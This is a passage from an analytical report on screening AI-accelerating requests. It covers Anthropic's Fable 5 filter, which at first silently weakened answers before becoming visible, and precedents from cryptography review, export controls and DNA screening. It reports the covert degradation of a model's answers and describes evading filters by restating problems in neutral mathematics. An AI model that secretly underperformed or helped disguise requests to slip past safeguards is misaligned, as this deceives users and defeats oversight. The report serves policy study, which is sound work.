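Evidence from kernel writing also gives the reply some support. The agent in KernelArc's matrix test followed a playbook in which human experts had already identified the main optimisations. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six coding agents on 30 operations with 440 shapes, all taken from records of AI models in commercial use. The agents reached at most about 10% of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed. The shortfall was greatest where the work required specialist knowledge rather than general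 coding ability. An agent with a library of expert advice and example kernels did much better, matching or beating hand-tuned code in a case study.

The reply fails for tensor schemes. The problem fits on one line and has been public for decades, while AlphaTensor needed a week of training on 64 TPU cores, with another 1,600 playing the game. Once a formulation is published, other people can reuse it with no extra effort. They could also ask an ordinary AI model that knows about neural networks to write the formal statement, then give only that statement to the mathematics-only system.

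This makes some of the screen's potential mistakes less serious. If stating the problem was most of the work, letting it through gives the user relatively little. It matters more when the screen misses problems that are easy to state and hard to solve. These are mostly in the proof-or-count group, where the text contains the fewest clues.

Removing the AI details can also make the answer harder to use. *FastKernels* (2026) took 71 modules, all parts of larger AI models, for which agents had written successful kernels. When it also replaced the smaller operations inside those modules with kernels that agents had written separately, 26 modules stopped giving correct results. One image-recognition module stayed correct, but its speed-up fell from 30 times to 7. Having the agents write the kernels in sequence raised the number of correct modules from 45 to 80. A user who wants that benefit has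 to submit more of the surrounding model, which gives a filter more to recognise.

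## What happened when a company filtered requests about building AI?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose language model with a filter on requests about building frontier AI (models near the limit of what anyone can currently make). Anthropic gave its reasons for the filter, changed how it worked within two days, and explained the change. The case gives some idea of the drawbacks of such a filter in practice.

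Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially offered only to a few vetted partners. For the general release, Anthropic added several classifiers that detect requests in risky areas. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, these cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train another one), and work that would accelerate frontier AI.

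### A limit that users would not see

Anthropic gave three examples of the AI work it wanted to limit: pretraining pipelines, which prepare and supply the text for a model's main phase of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that training over many machines; and accelerator design. It added that the filter shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research or development.

Anthropic filtered these requests mainly because other developers might use Claude to build systems as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. It said it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms mainly restrain customers who intend to follow them. A filter would also avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

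In the first version, Anthropic chose not to tell users when the filter acted. If someone asked a question that set off the cybersecurity or biology classifier, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would get a notice. For frontier AI development, Fable 5 would carry on answering but do the work less well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It lists three possible methods:

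- Prompt modification changes the instructions that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that a program adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

Weakening a model in one area can have side effects. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of this method caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The version it released did not increase the signs of distress.

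Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This forecast doesn't measure the filter's accuracy, because some of the 300 requests could have been harmless, and the filter could have missed many others that were about frontier AI.

Anthropic disclosed the policy in a 319-page document, where a customer could easily have overlooked it. In its launch post, Anthropic described only the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of these sent a request to Opus 4.8.

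### Objections and a quick reversal

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, objected on the day of the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He pointed out that ordinary software companies now train AI models too. His app has its own embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a program can compare, and its own reranker, which puts search results in a better order. He was also fine-tuning models like CLIP, which had been a frontier research project five years earlier. Anthropic's examples didn't show where frontier development ended and normal product work began.

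Ready also objected to the secrecy. If Claude gave bad advice about an AI component, Ready couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or the filter had interfered. Anthropic's forecast suggests that the filter would rarely have affected a travel app, but Claude's users couldn't check.

Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. The chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis was among those who called the policy "secret sabotage", according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

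Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy on 11 June. It kept the filter, but flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified every time. The change did not answer Ready's question about where frontier work begins. The News International describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation, but Anthropic's system card treats distillation as a separate problem with its own classifier.

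Hidden limits would do even more harm in a mathematics-only system. A programmer can often tell that advice is bad because the code doesn't work, but mathematicians expect a prover to fail on most hard problems. If the developer secretly weakened the prover on some of them, a user might conclude that a true conjecture was false or that a promising method didn't work. A proof checker can't detect this weakening because it only checks the proofs it is given, not whether the system would have found a correct one without the filter.

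### What a visible filter costs

Anthropic said it hid the filter because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it explained, and making them robust takes time. It could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and so block very few harmless requests.

The argument is that users can learn something from every notice about which requests the filter blocks. A developer who expects people to use that information has to block more than the requests it wants to stop, including many harmless ones. Anthropic therefore warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The company was defending an unpopular decision when it made this prediction, but the prediction seems reasonable.

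False positives matter less when the user still gets an answer. On Anthropic's website and in its apps, a flagged request automatically goes to Opus 4.8. Developers who connect their own software to Claude by default receive a refusal with a reason, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

A blocked request falls back to Opus 4.8, so the user loses only the difference between two models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic software tasks, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The gap was larger on the hardest part of FrontierCode, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. On RiemannBench, Mythos 5 scored 55% and Opus 4.8 scored 34%. The fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful, but it also makes a correct block less useful, because someone building a frontier model still gets help from Opus 4.8.

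How often users trigger a filter depends on what they do. Anthropic reported in its launch post that under 5% of sessions triggered any of Fable 5's safeguards. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on coding tasks they carry out by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on this test, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The trigger rates cover all the safeguards together, and the cybersecurity classifier may well have caused most of the interruptions.

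Reports from individual users have the same limitation. One developer complained in June that Fable 5 had repeatedly switched to Opus 4.8 during legitimate work on medical AI. That is a single account, and the medical content could have set off the biology classifier instead of the filter on AI development.

### The filter after June

The visible version had only just come into use when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 altogether. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates the suspension to 12 June, after a US government directive on export controls. The suspension was unrelated to the argument over the filter, and Anthropic later restored access.

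Anthropic then relaxed at least one of its other safeguards. At launch, Fable 5 had passed most questions on biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm. The size of the cut suggests that the first version had stopped much harmless work, though Anthropic may also have decided to accept more risk.

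It is unclear whether the filter on AI development is still in force. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, name only biology and cybersecurity as areas with additional safeguards. The card for Fable 5 described the filter in a section on "novel safeguards", but the contents list for Fable 5.1 has no such section. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again mentioned cybersecurity and biology in explaining why everyone could use Fable.

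Anthropic may have dropped the filter, but these omissions are weak evidence that it did. The launch post for Fable 5 also didn't mention the filter, even though the filter took effect that day. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the two models differ mainly in their biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but a filter that applied equally to both wouldn't be one of the differences.

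### Conversations contain more clues than problems

Even if the filter on Fable 5 were very accurate, we would learn little from it about problem-level screens, because it had an easier task. People use Fable 5 as a general assistant, so someone who wants help with a pretraining pipeline is likely to supply code, file names, error messages and an explanation of what has gone wrong. A long session may include much of the project.

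A filter that screens individual problems would receive none of this material. If someone restated a training pipeline as a repair shop, the filter might receive only a list of task durations and a limit on storage space.

Anthropic was trying to limit the training of frontier models, the most powerful ones, while leaving ordinary AI development alone. The two differ largely in scale and purpose, which makes context even more important. A user might mention thousands of accelerators or a travel app in conversation, but a general mathematical statement needn't include either.

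Anthropic can also examine traffic across conversations. It requires customers to let it keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A filter that judges each problem separately doesn't have this record of other requests.

### How many alarms would be right?

Anthropic later published accuracy figures for a different system, which looks for misuse in general. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to consider whether the conversation is safe. Claude then records:

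- whether the request may be harmful, and in what way
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation.

This takes little extra computation because the program has already stored the keys and values that attention needs for the conversation. It only has to process the new instruction and generate a few more tokens.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier is also an AI system and may have missed some misuse, so we can't treat 78% as the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches.

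A mathematics-only system couldn't easily assess itself in this way. Zhang and colleagues expect assessments to improve as models become more capable, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. But a mathematics-only system is meant to know nothing about AI, so its developer would need a second model that knows about AI to judge its conversations. Self-assessment also runs after the user has received the answer. It can still help find accounts that keep breaking the rules, but by then a user may have published an algorithm, which can't be taken back.

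A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces a lot of false alarms when the target is rare. As an illustration, suppose 300 requests in a million are about frontier AI development, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its filter to affect. A detector with the accuracy of self-assessment would catch

0.78 × 300 = 234

of them, and would wrongly flag

0.01 × 999,700 = 9,997

of the rest. Only 234 of the 10,231 alarms would be right, or about 2%. The person reviewing them would look at roughly 43 harmless requests for every one that mattered.

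This calculation combines figures from different settings, so it isn't an estimate of how well the Fable 5 filter worked. The 78% and 1% come from whole conversations about many kinds of misuse. The 0.03% was a forecast of the share of requests the filter would affect, which may differ from the share that were real targets.

The forecast implies that Anthropic expected its hidden filter to be much more selective than self-assessment. If a filter affects only 0.03% of traffic, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.03%, even if every request it flags is harmless. The forecast doesn't show how many real targets the filter would have missed to stay within that limit.

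*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes another Anthropic system with a similarly low rate of blocking, which refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This suggests that a filter can be hard to get around without blocking many harmless requests. Requests about AI development may be harder to filter, though, because the work has so much in common with other software engineering.

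The table shows how the share of alarms that are correct changes with the false-positive rate and with how common the targets are. In every row, the detector catches 78% of the targets. The last two rows use the earlier example of 4,000 mathematical problems, 40 of which could speed up AI.

| Requests | Targets | False-positive rate | Targets caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
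| 1,000,000 | 300 | 1% | 234 | 9,997 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.05% | 234 | 500 | 32% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 31 | 40 | 44% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 5% | 31 | 198 | 14% |

A mathematics-only system might have an advantage here, because AI-accelerating problems could make up a larger share of what people submit to a system for hard mathematics and code. Most people who use a general assistant want help with something unrelated to frontier AI. If one in every 100 problems were a target, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would be right about almost half of the problems it flagged. But a screen for bare problems would probably have a higher false-positive rate.

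## How have other fields screened sensitive mathematics and technology?

Long before Anthropic filtered requests about building AI, governments screened research and goods with both harmless and harmful uses. American experience with cryptography, exports and synthetic DNA gives some idea of what a screener needs to know. A 2025 proposal for an international agreement would apply some of the same methods to AI research.

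### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is the closest precedent, because the sensitive material was theorems and algorithms. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the US government's communications and intercepts those of other countries. In the 1970s it began to worry that university research would give foreign governments codes the NSA couldn't break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already had.

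In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association that was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting them might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA, though its director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Martin Hellman of Stanford, whose papers Meyer had in mind, had already tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency's staff wouldn't tell him which areas to avoid.

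Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency could also stop inventors from disclosing their work by requiring the Patent Office to issue a secrecy order. The Patent Office used a classified list of sensitive fields to decide which applications the agencies should review. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), complained that an order needed only an agency head's opinion that disclosure would harm national security, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

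In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device. He could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years for disclosing how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted the orders the same year.

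A later secrecy order resulted from a single phrase in a patent application. In 1986 three Israeli computer scientists applied for a US patent on a way to prove your identity without revealing the secret that proves it. Landau explains in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the application mentioned "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. The Army asked for the order, although the inventors had already given talks about the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. American scientists and a reporter called the NSA, and the government withdrew the order within two days.

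Reviewers could also miss something important because a proposal was too general. The NSA reviewed research proposals on cryptography for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. It approved one from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, the system that by 2014 secured most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA had some of the world's best cryptographers, and nothing suggests that Rivest was hiding anything. But the reviewers had only a description of an unsolved problem, which is also all that a problem-level screen receives.

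By 1980 the NSA was more alert, and it told the NSF that new proposals from Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman would probably produce results too harmful to publish. The NSF funded both anyway. Adleman's grant moved the main check from the proposed research to its results by requiring him to report any that might need to be classified and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them.

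### What voluntary review achieved

The dispute led to the creation of the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or delays. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, but did not have to do what the NSA asked.

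Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and found security implications in two. Landau puts the total for the same year at 35, with changes requested in two. On either count, the agency objected to about one paper in 20. By early 1988, according to Landau, authors had submitted more than 500. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93% of submissions (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*).

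These figures don't measure how much sensitive work the scheme caught, because they leave out papers that authors chose not to submit. Pierce (1984) argued in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the scheme had failed because researchers were ignoring it. The later total of 500 suggests that participation improved, or that he was too pessimistic.

The NSA also had little power over a paper once copies were circulating. In 1989 Xerox officials said the agency had asked them not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. One of Merkle's reviewers passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review system lasted about a decade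 and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

The system had some advantages that a screen for AI-accelerating mathematics would lack. The NSA could name the topics that concerned it, and authors generally knew that their papers were about codes. Wallerstein adds that the NSA was expert in the subject and that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. He thought the government would find it far harder to judge papers in other fields. In 2026, OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems, more than 40 times the number of papers that cryptographers published in a year.

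Some of the mathematics relevant to cryptography didn't look like cryptography. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can quickly split a large number into its prime factors. A faster factoring method would threaten RSA, but a paper could present the method entirely as number theory. Davida, the only member of the study group to vote against its plan, objected that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems.

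### Lists of goods and knowledge of their use

Export controls screen both the item being sold and its intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether a seller needs a licence depends mainly on the item's classification number on that list and the country of destination, so the seller can check without knowing much about the customer. According to BIS, officials may still consider a listed item's end use when they review a licence application.

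The other kind, known as catch-all controls, covers items that wouldn't normally need a licence. *EAR Part 744*, a presentation by BIS officials Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, explains that these rules apply when the seller knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when BIS informs the seller of one. The rule on nuclear weapons covers every item under BIS's export regulations, so even an ordinary pump could need a licence. Under the rule on missiles, described in *Missile Technology*, an unlisted part for use in certain countries needs a licence if it is for a rocket or drone that can travel at least 300 kilometres, or if the seller doesn't know what the rocket or drone can do.

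Such rules are meant to prevent people from contributing to the spread of weapons. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) traces one of them, on the activities of Americans, to a 1994 presidential order with that aim. A list can't achieve this alone, because a weapons programme also needs ordinary tools and parts, and requiring a licence for all of them would delay a lot of harmless trade.

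Pierce gives an example of a list that was too broad. In the early 1980s the arms export rules covered any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make an item on the government's munitions list. A federal appeals court pointed out that this would include the basic principles of the diesel engine, since the list included military trucks. A screen that blocked all mathematics useful for AI would also cover linear algebra.

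Catch-all rules avoid this problem by requiring more of the seller. The legal definition of knowledge includes having "reason to know", so a seller who notices that a customer's story makes no sense can't safely ignore it. BIS also publishes lists of risky customers, but Tongele and colleagues warn that its list of military customers is incomplete, so sellers still have to make their own checks. BIS can put a foreign customer on a separate list if it has been unable to verify what the customer does with American goods. Before selling to that customer, a seller must get a statement of who will use the goods, where and for what, and a commitment to cooperate with inspections.

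A problem-level screen receives none of this information. A company that ran a mathematics-only system could ask its users the same questions, but the answers would be harder to check. An inspector can ask to see a machine or the paperwork for its resale, but a customer could copy an algorithm into any number of programs and still have the original to show the inspector.

### Why DNA companies can check the order itself

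DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order. The customer sends a sequence of letters, and the company decides whether to make it. This looks much like a problem-level screen, since the company starts with text that may not indicate its purpose.

A DNA sequence largely determines what the molecule can do, whoever receives it. US guidance in the Federal Register (2023) defines "sequences of concern" as those that may contribute to disease or other harm, and a company can compare each order with a database of such sequences. A scheme for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications isn't dangerous in this sense, because it does the same thing in a weather model as in a language model. Screeners can judge an item by its content when the content determines the hazard. Otherwise they need facts about the user or the use, as they do under the catch-all export rules.

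Restatement is also a much smaller problem for DNA than for mathematics. The government's 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, but the 2023 version covers every type of synthetic genetic material, partly because laboratories can convert one type into another. RNA has the letter U where DNA has T, so a program can translate one into the other and then search the same database. Nobody has a complete set of such rules for mathematics, where a question about attention can be restated as one about optimal transport.

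Companies that follow the US framework on DNA synthesis check the customer's legitimacy as well as the sequence ordered, according to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so recognising the sequence doesn't show how it will be used.

The US framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis, issued in April 2024, required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Its definition of sequences of concern was due to broaden in October 2026, but in May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the whole framework.

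Much of the screening of DNA synthesis orders is voluntary. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* says that many of the largest companies already screen orders and keep records, and it calls for a law requiring both. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would make companies screen every order and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy, according to a summary on Congress Docket. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) attributes gaps in the existing system partly to letting companies certify their own compliance.

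Some laboratories make DNA on their own machines instead of ordering it. The 2024 framework asks manufacturers to build screening into these machines, according to the Center for Health Security's *FAQs*. This would be harder for mathematics, since anyone running an open-source search program on their own computer can delete any check in it.

### A draft agreement to restrict AI research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

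The draft also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make these limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹ (a reduction by a factor of 3⁵ = 243), which is below the threshold for needing approval.

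Restricted research is research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, or make the agreement harder to verify. The draft gives four examples:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that greatly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways to spread training over unmonitored sites or evade the limits
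- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

The definition has no separate rule for general mathematics or computing. A faster way to multiply matrices is neither a training method nor a particular application, so somebody would have to judge it by its likely effect on AI. A scheme with 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves about 2% of the multiplications, which is too little to call dramatic. The transformer would probably have qualified, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Many savings from restated problems might therefore be too small to count individually, though they could add up.

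A Research Controls division with a representative from each member country would make the decisions. It would classify restricted research as either controlled (allowed but monitored) or prohibited. It could also change the definitions and answer questions from researchers who weren't sure how the rules applied to their work. Each country would set up a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. A mathematician who stumbled on a faster algorithm, as Strassen did, could report it this way.

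The draft relies mostly on facts about people and machines to check compliance. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips and could rerun declared programs to confirm what those programs did. They could also limit the chips' numerical precision to help tell AI from other work, which is similar to using a kernel's number format as a clue to its purpose.

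Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers would be harder to detect. A mathematics-only system could make such projects more common, because someone with little training could submit a published problem and get an answer that once required a specialist.

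The draft also forbids countries from assisting prohibited research, including by hosting it or supplying controlled tools. A country that lets a company offer a mathematics-only system might therefore have to require the company to find out who its users are and what they want the answers for.
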